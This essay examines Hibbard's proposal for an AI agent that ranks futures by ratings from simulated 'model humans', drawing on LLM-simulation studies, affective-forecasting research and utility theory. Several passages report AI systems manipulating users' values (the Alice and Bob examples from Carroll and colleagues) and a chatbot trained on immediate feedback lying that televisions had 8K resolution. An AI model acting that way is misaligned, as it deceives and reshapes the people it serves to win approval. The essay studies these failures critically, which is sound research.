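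The two projects differ in their models, their information about people and their questions, so we can't tell how much each difference matters. One result suggests that familiar questions make the simulations look more accurate than they are. People tend to stay with a default, the option they get if they do nothing. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment, but not in a new experiment designed to reveal it. The literature describes the classic experiment at length, so the twins may have reproduced the published finding instead of simulating how the people would choose.

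### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Peng and colleagues found that even when they averaged their digital twins' answers over everyone, the averages were typically off by 0.35 standard deviations, about the same error as asking ten people at random. In Park and colleagues' survey, the corresponding figure was 0.16 when the models had the richest information.

Other work simulates whole groups instead of individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested predictions on questions held back from surveys of a kind used in training. Both the predictions and the national figure were fairly close to the real distribution. About 4.5 percent of the predicted answers would have to move to another option to match it, compared with 5.6 percent when using the national figure.

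The digital twins' answers also shared some biases. They were more favorable to hiring by algorithm than the answers of the people the twins imitated, and they rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive. They also tended to be socially desirable. Model humans with the same biases would probably overrate futures in which an AI system runs much of people's lives, and Hibbard's agent would be choosing among such futures.

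The twins were also too similar to one another. Their answers varied less than the real people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In Park and colleagues' survey, the spread of the simulated answers was 87 percent of the real spread, even when the models had the richest information. This matters for the function $f$, which is supposed to give more weight to people with low ratings. Suppose three people would rate a future at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and their model humans give ratings halfway between these and the group's average. The plain average stays at 0.63. But with the function $f(x) = (3x - x^2)/2$, the future's score rises from 0.68 to 0.73, because the simulated rating understates how badly off the third person is.

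Peng and colleagues found that twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, who may well be the people $f$ is meant to protect. This problem looks easier to fix. In Park and colleagues' survey, when models had the richest information about each person, their accuracy differed less by education and income than did people's consistency in repeating their own answers.

Simulations also tend to exaggerate the effect of a change in circumstances. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, simulations given the richest information produced effects about five times too large relative to the spread of answers. They still ranked the experiments well by effect size, with a correlation of 0.92. That might be enough to rank futures for one person, but equation 12 also requires the right magnitudes.

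### Model humans that are too consistent

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2025), Liu, Geng and colleagues asked five language models to predict which of two gambles a person would choose. They had 9,831 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people. They defined rationality as always choosing the gamble with the higher expected value, meaning the higher average payoff.

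People's real choices correlated with this standard at 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices, its predictions correlated with the standard at 0.94 and with the real choices at only 0.61. More capable models generally predicted more rational people, and the correlation rose from 0.57 for the smaller version of Llama 3 to 0.80 for the larger one. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisy and sometimes did not reflect the probabilities at all. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, and those predictions were closer to what people actually chose.

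They suggest that the problem comes partly from the training text, because writers and editors remove mistakes before publishing. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues had language models infer what somebody wanted from what the person chose, and compared their inferences with those people drew from the same choices. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. People also expect others to be more rational than they are, so someone who checks a model of a person by talking to it may find it lifelike because it lacks the real person's inconsistencies.

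The models in this study date from 2024, but newer ones behave similarly. The players Claude simulated in Park and colleagues' games stayed too close to the choice that earns the most money, and adding interview or survey data did not change this. Training a smaller model on other participants' choices corrected this error but made the simulated players too generous. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models built to reason before answering maximise expected gains unless they are told otherwise.

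The evidence is mixed. In a gambling task in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), two models chose far more consistently than people, but all the models distorted probabilities more than people did. However, the models were making their own choices, not imitating anyone.

Maximising expected money is a stricter standard than von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Anyone who always takes the gamble with the higher expected value meets all four, but someone who dislikes risk and turns down a fair bet may meet them too. A simulated person who always maximises expected value therefore meets the conditions, even though the real person may not. If designers tested model humans for consistency and found that they passed, they would learn only about their models. They would need experiments on real people to learn whether a utility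 function can represent human values.

When people are choosing between two products, adding a third that is clearly worse than one of them tends to make that one more popular. Peng and colleagues' twins did not show this attraction effect. Their preference between the first two products would look stable, as a utility function requires, while the preference of the people they imitate depends on what else is on offer.

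Hibbard's world model wouldn't necessarily have this flaw. It would learn from records of how people behave, including their muddled choices, and a program that left out the muddle would predict those records less well. But each extra bit in a program's length divides its score by four. Suppose describing a quirk takes 100 bits and including it doubles the probability of each recorded answer in which the quirk appears. The longer program scores higher only if there are more than 200 such answers. A quirk shared by billions of people would easily appear in that many, but one that belongs to a single person might not. The world model would then give that person the habits of people in general, much as the digital twins do.

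### Futures without precedent

The hardest futures to rate are those unlike anything in the records. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. As an example, he says he would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had an opportunity to show it. A music service can predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar band because it has data on many other listeners, but there are no data on how people respond to things that have never happened.

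De Font-Reaulx thinks the problem can be solved, because people value many things because they lead to other things they value. If a woman wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine helps, we can infer, without ever seeing her in a clinic, that she values being vaccinated. In the same way, we can predict that people would want to avoid a catastrophe of a completely new kind, since it would destroy things we know they care about. A utility function contains only the final numbers, so he wants machines to learn the connections between values as well.

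This seems right for futures that are good or bad for familiar reasons. It helps less when familiar values conflict in a new future. If nobody aged, people would have more time for almost everything they enjoy, but there might be very little room for children. The past behavior of someone who has never faced that choice may not show what they would choose. The method also assumes that people value a thing according to how much they expect it to contribute to their other goals. A model human built on that assumption will be more consistent than many real people, so the method may overstate people's rationality, as Liu and colleagues found in their own work.

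De Font-Reaulx leaves open what to do about values that rest on false beliefs, such as those of a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless. In equation 10, the model human keeps today's beliefs unless something in the display corrects them. If the smoker explores a future with plenty of cigarettes and never comes across a hospital, the rating of that future will reflect the false belief.

In the experiments with simulated people, researchers could check each prediction because the person was there to answer. Designers could do something similar for Hibbard's agent by showing a sample of displays to real people and comparing their ratings with those of their model humans. This would be worth doing and would probably catch gross errors. But the agent compares far more futures than anyone could look at and picks the one with the highest score, which the model humans probably overrate. Ratings of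 a random sample would give little evidence about how real people would rate that future.

Some of these ratings may have no correct value, because the real person might have no settled opinion about a world unlike any they have known. Even on ordinary survey questions, Park and colleagues' participants gave the same answers only four times out of five when asked again two weeks later. The model human would produce a number even if the real person had no opinion for it to match.

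## Judging a future by seeing it instead of living it

In equation 10, every rating comes from a visitor who looks around a future but never lives there. How much accuracy this loses depends on how well people can tell in advance what a life would be like. Someone living in a future also may not be a better judge of it than a visitor.

### Two meanings of utility

Economists usually infer something's utility from people's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, call this decision utility and contrast it with experienced utility, which is how pleasant or unpleasant something is while it lasts. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" in the experienced sense in 1789.

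Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He gasps and pulls his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock and doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

In equation 9, people rate what they have just lived through, so their ratings measure something close to experienced utility. In equation 10, a model human who cares about how life in a future feels has to rely on predicted utility, Kahneman and colleagues' term for a belief about how something will feel. The man with amnesia predicts badly because he has no memories to go on, and other people's memories are systematically unreliable.

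### Peaks, ends and durations

In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people watched sixteen short film clips. Half were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each clip had a version of about 45 seconds and one of about two minutes. Viewers moved a slider to show how they felt moment by moment, and afterwards said how much pleasure or discomfort the clip had given them overall. The average of the most intense moment and the final moment predicted these overall judgments well, with a correlation of 0.77 for the pleasant clips and 0.69 for the unpleasant ones. Once the researchers allowed for that average, the length of the clip made almost no difference.

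Patients in a Toronto hospital showed the same pattern when they reported their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. The procedure lasted 23 minutes on average and varied a lot, but its length correlated at only 0.03 with the patients' later ratings of total pain. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable, though for many patients less painful than the minutes before it, and those who had it remembered the whole procedure as less bad.

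People also base choices on such memories. Thirty-two volunteers held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they held the other hand in the water for 90 seconds, and the experimenter secretly warmed the water by one degree during the last 30. When they had to pick one trial to repeat, 69 percent picked the longer one, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter trial and more. Of the 21 people who had clearly felt the pain ease at the end, 17 picked the longer trial.

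The episodes were short and people underwent them passively, and Kahneman and colleagues call the findings illustrative. The wording of the questions may also have contributed to the results. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) cites evidence that people take a request for an overall judgment to mean an average, and that they pay more attention to duration when the context discourages this reading.

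Hibbard's agent avoids this problem, more or less by accident, because each display covers only a short interval and the agent adds up the ratings itself. Suppose someone rates the cold water at 0.2, the slightly warmer water at 0.4 and a dry towel at 0.7. Over 90 seconds, the short trial adds up to 60 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.7 = 33 and the long trial to 60 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.4 = 24, so the agent would choose the short one. Its model humans still rate one future at a time, which is the worse way to ask. People who compare descriptions of a short and a long trial side by side almost always choose the shorter, but most people who judge them one by one go by peak and end. Showing model humans a whole life, as in Russell's films, would leave the adding up to people, who do it badly.

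Kahneman and colleagues also recommend adding up moments. They prove that this follows from a few conditions, chiefly that replacing one stretch of an experience with a better one improves the whole, whatever comes before and after. They admit that this condition would be unreasonable for events, since whether a strenuous walk is better than an afternoon with a book depends on whether you spent the morning playing tennis. It is more reasonable for feelings, because a tired player's report of the walk already includes the tiredness. The agent adds up ratings as if they came from people who had lived through the day, but a model human who looks in on the afternoon hasn't played tennis, so its rating doesn't include the tiredness.

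Without a discount, the order of events also doesn't affect the sum. A life that goes from misery to contentment gets the same total as the reverse, and slightly less with Hibbard's discount. Many people would prefer the life that improves. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, finds philosophical problems both with treating stretches of time separately and with ignoring their order.

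### Predicting how a life will feel

A visitor also has to predict how feelings will change. In two experiments that Kahneman and colleagues mention, people had the same food or music again and again for a week, and they could not foresee how their enjoyment of it would change. Most people are very surprised to learn that paraplegics are not always miserable and that lottery winners are not particularly happy. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people judge the long-term state of being paralysed by imagining the tragic event of becoming paralysed.

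A model human in equation 10 would have trouble avoiding this mistake, because it sees every difference from today at once and leaves before it can get used to any of them.

The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson and their colleagues have studied such errors, usually called the impact bias, a tendency to overestimate how much an event will affect one's feelings. Levine and colleagues recount that researchers found it in predictions about break-ups, academic promotions, elections and sports results. Football fans overestimated how much their team's victory or defeat would affect their happiness, largely because they expected to think about it more than they did. When fans first considered what else would be on their minds after the game, the error shrank but did not disappear. People also fail to foresee how quickly they will adjust.

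Levine and colleagues argue that part of this gap comes from how researchers asked the questions. In a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how they will feel "in general" some time afterwards. Later they report how they feel in general, but this time nobody mentions the event. Someone who has just imagined losing an election may well think the first question is about the loss.

To test this, Levine and colleagues questioned 439 students three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election and again one to three days after Barack Obama won. Some students predicted how happy they would feel in general, and others how happy they would feel about the result. After the election, the questions again asked some about their happiness in general and others about the result. In this study and a similar one about exam grades, students accurately predicted their feelings about the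 event. They overestimated only when they predicted their feelings in general and later reported them without any mention of the event. Most people had misread the general question, and a clearer version significantly reduced the error.

Wilson and Gilbert argued in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues' meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies, omitted many studies that contradicted its claim and miscoded some of those it included. Levine and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern stayed the same after they made the exclusions and coding changes their critics had recommended. They agree with Wilson and Gilbert that people overestimate how much events affect their general well-being, and mainly dispute how large the error is.

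Their finding is less reassuring for Hibbard's design than it looks, because people predicted accurately how they would feel *about* an event, not how they would feel day to day. Levine and colleagues cite a study in which people kept electronic diaries of their feelings before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A few months after the attacks, people felt intensely anxious, sad and angry about them, but their day-to-day feelings were no different from before. A model human exploring a future is constantly looking at its unusual features, which the people living there don't think about most of the time.

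Such errors can change the agent's decisions even when everybody correctly foresees what is good and what is bad. Suppose the agent can either prevent paralysis in 100 people or relieve chronic pain in 150, and people rate a healthy life at 0.8. If visitors rate life with paralysis at 0.2 and life with chronic pain at 0.5, preventing paralysis gains 100 × 0.6 = 60 points and relieving pain gains 150 × 0.3 = 45, so the agent prevents paralysis. But if the people who live with these conditions would rate them at 0.6 and 0.4, the true gains are 20 and 60, and relieving pain would have done more good. Averaging the ratings of more visitors won't correct the error if they all share it.

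The designers could reduce the error by wording the question carefully. They could ask model humans how an ordinary day in this future would go for someone who had lived there for ten years, and have them consider the routine parts of life first. The results with football fans and with clearer questions suggest this would help somewhat.

### Experiences nobody has had

The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that for some experiences, bias is not the only difficulty. Someone who has never seen colour can't know what seeing it is like until they do. Paul thinks the same is true of having a first child and, in her more fanciful example, of becoming a vampire. People learn something from such an experience that they could not have learned any other way, and it may also change what they care about. If you can't know what an experience will be like, you can't give it a value on that basis, so you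 can't compare expected utilities in the normal way. Paul suggests that people may choose such an experience to find out what it is like.

Hibbard's agent would have to compare many futures like this, in which people might have new senses or stop ageing. A model of a present-day human would see people having these experiences but would not learn what the experiences are like, however detailed the display.

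One can reply that people often don't need to live through something to judge it. They know that drowning is bad without having drowned, for example. They can also ask those with first-hand experience, as prospective parents ask parents. A model human could likewise question the inhabitants of the future it is exploring.

The reply seems right about ignorance, but it doesn't address changed values. A parent who says having children was worth it is judging by a parent's values, and the inhabitants of a strange future will judge it by whatever values it has given them. If model humans adopt the inhabitants' verdict, the agent can raise its score by changing the inhabitants, as it could under equation 9.

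### When the person living there is the worse judge

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Inside, they would believe everything was really happening. Nozick thought people would have good reason not to plug in, because they want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them.

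Someone inside this machine would report a wonderful life, so an agent using equation 9 would put everybody in a tank. But under equation 10, a model of a present-day human can see the tanks and will probably give that future a low rating.

Some people may refuse the machine because they distrust it or are attached to the life they have, so the thought experiment doesn't settle what is good for people. But anyone who would refuse a machine they trusted must value something besides how life feels, and for that person experienced utility is an incomplete measure. Kahneman and colleagues accept this limit. They apply their theory only where a separate value judgment has made experienced utility a relevant standard, which they say is not the case for all human outcomes. They also note reasons to leave people's decisions alone even when people misjudge what they will enjoy, such as the value of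 freedom and the risk that those with the power to intervene will abuse it.

Another reason to distrust the resident is that the agent may have produced the resident's values. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may find it easier to soothe her worries about her health than to keep encouraging her. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, although she would have been horrified by this outcome at the start.

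To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues let a person's reward function change over time. Two of the goals they compare are these:

$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The symbol $\theta_t$ stands for the person's state of mind at step $t$, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. A person in this state of mind gives the score $R_{\theta_t}$ to what happens when the agent takes action $a_t$ and the world moves from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$. Under the real-time goal, the person judges each moment by the values they have at that moment (equation 9), while under the initial goal they judge every moment by the values they started with (equation 10).

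In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI system can turn Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories by showing them to him. The first exposure scores −100 by his original values, and each later one scores 100 by his new values. A system with the real-time goal comes out ahead from the third exposure on, so it converts him. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a person with two possible sets of values who can't go back from the new set to the old. If life after the change would score higher on average in the long run, a system that looks far enough ahead will cause the change. Hibbard wants his agent to look far ahead, which would make this problem worse under equation 9.

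The initial goal protects Bob if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts out as a believer, the system keeps him that way and pulls him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They add that periodic relearning, which Hibbard relies on to keep the agent up to date, may not undo it, because a locked-in person may ask to stay as they are.

Judging by present values can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, and he will hate it if he becomes one. A system that serves his initial values encourages him to write and to keep writing, even though he now scores every step at −10. The display in equation 10 wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the model human could see that the poet is unhappy and still approve,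 since his ambition never depended on being happy.

The mathematics gives no reason to count the poet's later values but not the converted Bob's, because it doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. If we replace the conspiracy theories with music lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, the numbers stay the same, but most parents would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals, including judging by the person's final values and by the values they would have had without the system. Each goal either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or makes the system too cautious to be of much use.

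One of the cautious goals might suit Hibbard's agent. It permits only behaviour that is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of values the person could come to hold. In a weaker version, the agent could use the lower of the visitor's and the resident's ratings. It would then reject the tanks because of the visitor's rating and the poet's career because of the resident's, but it would also reject the music lessons. Under the stricter rule, the system in Bob's case can do nothing.

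Carroll and colleagues suspect there may be no definitive answer to what is best for someone whose values change. They are somewhat reassured that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to.

### Feedback after the consequences are known

When a person's wants stay the same, seeing the consequences greatly improves their judgment. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on chatbots. Developers commonly train a chatbot to produce answers that people rate highly, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People usually rate the answers right after the conversation, so they have to guess how the advice will turn out. The chatbot can influence this guess, so training may reward it for raising false hopes.

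Most of the experiments used a simulated shop where each customer wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which models had it. Liang and colleagues gave a score of −1 if the customer bought something that lacked the feature and 0 if they bought nothing. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. A larger language model played the customers and gave the feedback used in training. When it rated conversations immediately, customer satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell below zero. In one case, the trained chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when none on offer did.

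In the alternative method, the larger model first simulated the outcome of the purchase, then gave a rating that took that outcome into account. Liang and colleagues compared the resulting chatbots in a study with 200 real people, who rated the service once after the conversation and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
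|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally happy with both chatbots until they found out what they had bought. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had actually done.

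This result favours Hibbard's design, in which model humans explore an outcome before they rate it, so the agent can't earn a high rating by describing a bad outcome attractively. Liang and colleagues argue that such a method helps even when the simulated outcomes are partly wrong. The errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, they argue, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading people.

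But hindsight in this experiment only meant being told whether a product had a certain feature. Nobody lived with the television, and the requirement stayed the same throughout. Liang and colleagues accept that outcomes unfolding over many stages would need more elaborate simulations. Their analysis also depends heavily on the assumption that the user's preferences are fixed. A later judge knows more about the consequences but has also been exposed to the agent's influence for longer. If the chatbot could persuade customers that they had never really wanted 8K resolution, a late rating would reward it for doing so. Carroll and colleagues make this objection to judging by a person's final values.

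In Equation 10, someone with earlier values sees later facts, which is meant to inform them about a future without letting it influence their values. This seems right for questions of fact. It works less well for things people can learn only by living somewhere, such as how quickly they get used to it, and for values they would have good reason to change.

### What Hibbard's defence covers

Hibbard grants that visualising a future is less accurate than experiencing it, but thinks that an immersive display that engages senses besides sight can reveal a lot about people's health, freedom and happiness. He therefore finds it reasonable to expect that people "in the aggregate" will give low values to catastrophes they visualise.

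The psychology supports him on this point. According to the research summary in Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), people predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad, and their notable errors are about how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. Onlookers can also tell how much someone is suffering. In the colonoscopy study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute, and the peak and end of these estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later verdicts. The impact bias may help, since people who exaggerate how bad a disaster would feel will give it a lower rating. Extinction can only be judged by visualising it, because nobody would be there to experience it.

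Hibbard's defence doesn't apply to most of the agent's decisions, which would be between futures that are not catastrophes. People can be right that paralysis and chronic pain are both bad and still misjudge how they compare, as in the example above. The agent may also pass over good futures that look alarming to a visitor, such as one where people live contentedly with bodies or customs we would find repellent.

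The opposite mistake is to overrate futures that look pleasant. In 2019 Hibbard asked how people today would value a future without challenges compared with one in which they had to overcome them. A world in which machines do everything might look like a long holiday to someone who has just come from a job. In 1976 the economist Tibor Scitovsky thought that American consumers spent too much on comfort and too little on pleasure. Kahneman and colleagues point out that he had no measurements of experienced utility and could appeal only to his readers' intuitions. If he was right, model humans learned from such consumers would probably overrate comfortable futures.

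Hibbard's defence also assumes that visitors would recognise a catastrophe when they saw it. A short visit may not reveal a disaster in which people have lost something important, such as the ability to run their own affairs. Even Nozick's tanks are easy to spot only if the display shows the room they stand in. If the agent built the display from what the inhabitants see and hear, the visitor would find the same paradise as the people in the tanks and would have no reason to rate it low.

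## What preferences must be like for a utility function to represent them

The ratings in equation 10 are numbers, so the agent can always average them and compare the averages, but the averages may not rank actions as the people themselves would. Even a single person's ranking can be matched by averaging numbers only if that person's preferences meet the four conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

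### The four conditions

A woman with a damaged hip has three possible futures. In A she recovers fully, in B she has a permanent limp, and in C she can't leave her bed. She prefers A to B and B to C. An operation would lead to A with some probability and to C otherwise, while declining it would lead to B for certain.

In Hibbard's notation, $L \prec M$ means she prefers lottery $M$ to lottery $L$, $L \approx M$ means she has no preference between them, and $L \preceq M$ means either $L \prec M$ or $L \approx M$. The expression $pL + (1-p)K$ stands for a lottery that yields $L$ with probability $p$ and $K$ otherwise.

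The first condition, completeness, requires a verdict on every pair of lotteries:

$$\text{exactly one of } L \prec M,\quad M \prec L,\quad L \approx M \text{ holds}$$

The woman's ranking of A, B and C is complete. It would be incomplete if she found two futures incomparable, such as raising children and spending her life at sea. This differs from thinking them equally good, because slightly better pay at sea would break a tie but might still leave her undecided between incomparable lives. Hibbard describes incompleteness as not knowing, like a voter who has heard nothing about either candidate. More information would help the voter, but the woman may already know both lives well.

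Transitivity requires that preferences don't run in a circle:

$$\text{if } K \preceq L \text{ and } L \preceq M, \text{ then } K \preceq M$$

Anyone who ranks flats purely by size meets this condition. Suppose instead that three flats measure 50, 60 and 70 square metres and cost $1,000, $1,100 and $1,200 a month. A tenant ignores a $100 difference in rent and takes the larger flat, but would rather save $200 than gain 20 square metres. The tenant prefers the second flat to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third, so none of them is best.

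Continuity requires that every future between two others has an equivalent gamble:

$$\text{if } K \preceq L \preceq M, \text{ then } pK + (1-p)M \approx L \text{ for some } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

The woman meets the continuity condition if, at some chance of success, the operation is exactly as good to her as the limp. Someone who thinks that no benefit could justify any added chance of human extinction, however small, violates it. A utility function whose values are ordinary numbers can't represent that view, because once the added chance is small enough, it lowers expected utility by less than the benefit raises it.

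Independence requires that a shared possibility makes no difference to a comparison:

$$\text{if } L \prec M, \text{ then } pL + (1-p)K \prec pM + (1-p)K \text{ for any } K \text{ and } 0 < p \leq 1$$

Independence requires that the woman, who prefers recovery to a limp, also prefer a coin toss between recovery and confinement to bed over a coin toss between a limp and confinement to bed. A doctor with one dose of a drug and two patients might violate this condition. He thinks it slightly better for Ann to get the dose than for Bob, but he would rather toss a coin than give it to Ann, because the toss gives Bob a chance. Under independence, he should prefer giving it to Ann, because the toss might give it to Bob instead, which he considers worse.

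### What the theorem proves

If a person meets all four conditions, there is a utility function $u$ such that

$$L \prec M \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_i p_i\,u(A_i) < \sum_i q_i\,u(A_i)$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of future $A_i$ in $L$ and $M$. The converse also holds, as Peterson shows in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*. If such a function exists, the person meets all four conditions, so breaking even one of them means that no such function exists. The mathematics is not in doubt. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, and Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, wrote out proofs that a computer can check line by line.

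With finitely many futures, the proof assigns the best one a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, any other future is exactly as good as some gamble between those two, and that future's utility is the chance of getting the best one in the gamble. If the woman has no preference between a limp and an operation with a 90 percent chance of success, the limp has a utility of 0.9.

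Independence then lets her swap each future in a lottery for its equivalent gamble. A treatment that leads to full recovery half the time and to a limp otherwise is as good as a gamble with a 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 chance of full recovery. Every lottery therefore reduces to a chance of the best future. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and she prefers the lottery where it is highest.

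The endpoints 0 and 1 were arbitrary. By the theorem, any function $au + b$ with $a$ above zero represents the same preferences, and no other function does. The change is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which leaves the temperatures themselves the same. The limp is therefore nine tenths of the way from bed to recovery on every such scale. Numbers with this property are cardinal, because the ratios between their differences are meaningful. Ordinal numbers, such as places in a race, show only the order.

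### Numbers that only rank

Ordinal numbers are much easier to get. Suppose that someone's preferences among futures are complete and transitive, and that the futures are countable, meaning that one could list them as $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and so on. Hibbard's futures are countable because he builds them in discrete steps from a finite stock of actions and observations. The following rule then ranks them correctly:

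$$u(x) = \sum_{n\,:\;x_n \prec x} 2^{-n}$$

Each future's number is a sum over all the futures worse than it. If $y$ is better than $x$, then $x$ and everything worse than $x$ are worse than $y$, so $y$ gets a higher number.

The rule doesn't need continuity or independence, but the spacing of its numbers is arbitrary because it depends on the order in which we list the options. If we list the woman's futures in the order A, B, C, they get 0.375, 0.125 and 0. If we list them as C, B, A, then A gets 0.75, B gets 0.5 and C gets 0. Both sets of numbers rank the futures correctly. But suppose an agent used them to decide whether she should have an operation that succeeds half the time. With the first set, the operation scores 0.1875 and the limp 0.125, so the agent would choose the operation. With the second, the operation scores 0.375 and the limp 0.5, so the agent would choose the limp.

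### Assigning the numbers first

In his 2014 book, Hibbard avoids having to assume the conditions on lotteries. He starts with complete and transitive preferences among futures, assigns numbers to the futures, and defines the value of a lottery as the average of its numbers. The resulting preferences among lotteries automatically satisfy continuity and independence. He writes that completeness and transitivity are sufficient "if we are satisfied" to derive preferences among lotteries this way. He considers them necessary too, because an agent without them may be unable to choose.

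He is right about the agent. If one average is below another, mixing the same thing into both in the same proportion leaves it below, so independence holds whatever the numbers are. Ratings also guarantee the first two conditions, because numbers can always be ranked, with ties where they are equal. If the tenant with circular preferences rated the three flats one at a time, the ratings would not be circular. An agent working from them would therefore meet all four conditions even though the tenant doesn't.

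Even when the person meets these conditions, the agent's preferences among lotteries may differ from the person's. Suppose two agents both rank the woman's futures correctly but space their utilities differently, and the operation has a 70 percent chance of success.

| | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| A, full recovery | 1 | 1 |
| B, permanent limp | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C, confined to bed | 0 | 0 |
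| Operation (70% A, 30% C) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Choice | Operate | Don't operate |

The agents rank every pair of futures the same way but disagree about the operation. Both meet the four conditions, but at most one of them does what the woman would want. Her ranking of the three futures can't show which, since it fits both scales. We would also have to know which gambles she accepts, and Hibbard's shortcut leaves out that information.

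### How much better, and at what risk

Hibbard's numbers come from ratings, so they are not arbitrary. A model human who rates the limp at 0.5 is judging, roughly, that it falls halfway between bed and full recovery. But this rating measures how much better one future is than another, while the theorem's numbers describe the risks that a person would take.

In a 1954 paper, Daniel Ellsberg showed that the word "utility" had been used for two different concepts. Nineteenth-century economists such as William Stanley Jevons and Alfred Marshall used it to analyse choices in which nothing was uncertain, while von Neumann and Morgenstern used it for an index of choices between gambles. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* explains that their formula for expected utility is formally identical to Daniel Bernoulli's from the eighteenth century, but has a somewhat different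 interpretation because it starts from preferences among lotteries. Hibbard, who starts from the value of each future and then averages, is closer to Bernoulli.

Strength of preference has its own mathematical theory. In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, Dyer and Sarin (1979) worked with "preference differences" between options whose results are certain. For example, someone might judge that going from being bedridden to walking with a limp is as large an improvement as going from a limp to full recovery. Enough consistent judgments of this kind yield a cardinal scale, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but without involving risk.

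The two scales can differ for the same person. The woman may rate the limp at 0.5 and still refuse any operation with less than a 90 percent chance of success, which gives the limp a utility of 0.9. She isn't contradicting herself, because judging the size of an improvement is different from deciding what risks to accept. Researchers measured both functions in 29 cases and found them to be the same in only three. In ten cases, people were more cautious than their strength of preference implied. The differences followed no single pattern, so designers couldn't fix the ratings with one standard correction.

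Others besides Hibbard pass over the difference. In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022), Dyer and Smith recount a conversation about people who score each aspect of an option without weighing it against another. Dyer points out that this tacitly assumes judgments about strength of preference. Smith objects that people do it all the time without mentioning that assumption, and Dyer agrees.

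### Harsanyi and Sen

Economists have also argued about this gap. In 1955 John Harsanyi published a theorem about combining the preferences of many people. It assumes that each person's preferences and society's ranking all meet the four conditions. It also assumes that society prefers one lottery to another whenever somebody considers it better and nobody considers it worse. Under these assumptions, society ranks lotteries by a sum of the individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

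Harsanyi took this as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen replied that the theorem's utilities are useful for predicting choices under uncertainty, but that nobody has to treat them as a measure of well-being. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, describes the technical form of this objection, which he and Sen share. If expected utility ranks lotteries correctly, then so does any increasing function of it, such as its square. The preferences give no reason to think that well-being follows expected utility rather than its square. On the squared scale, the woman's limp would be at 0.81 instead of 0.9.

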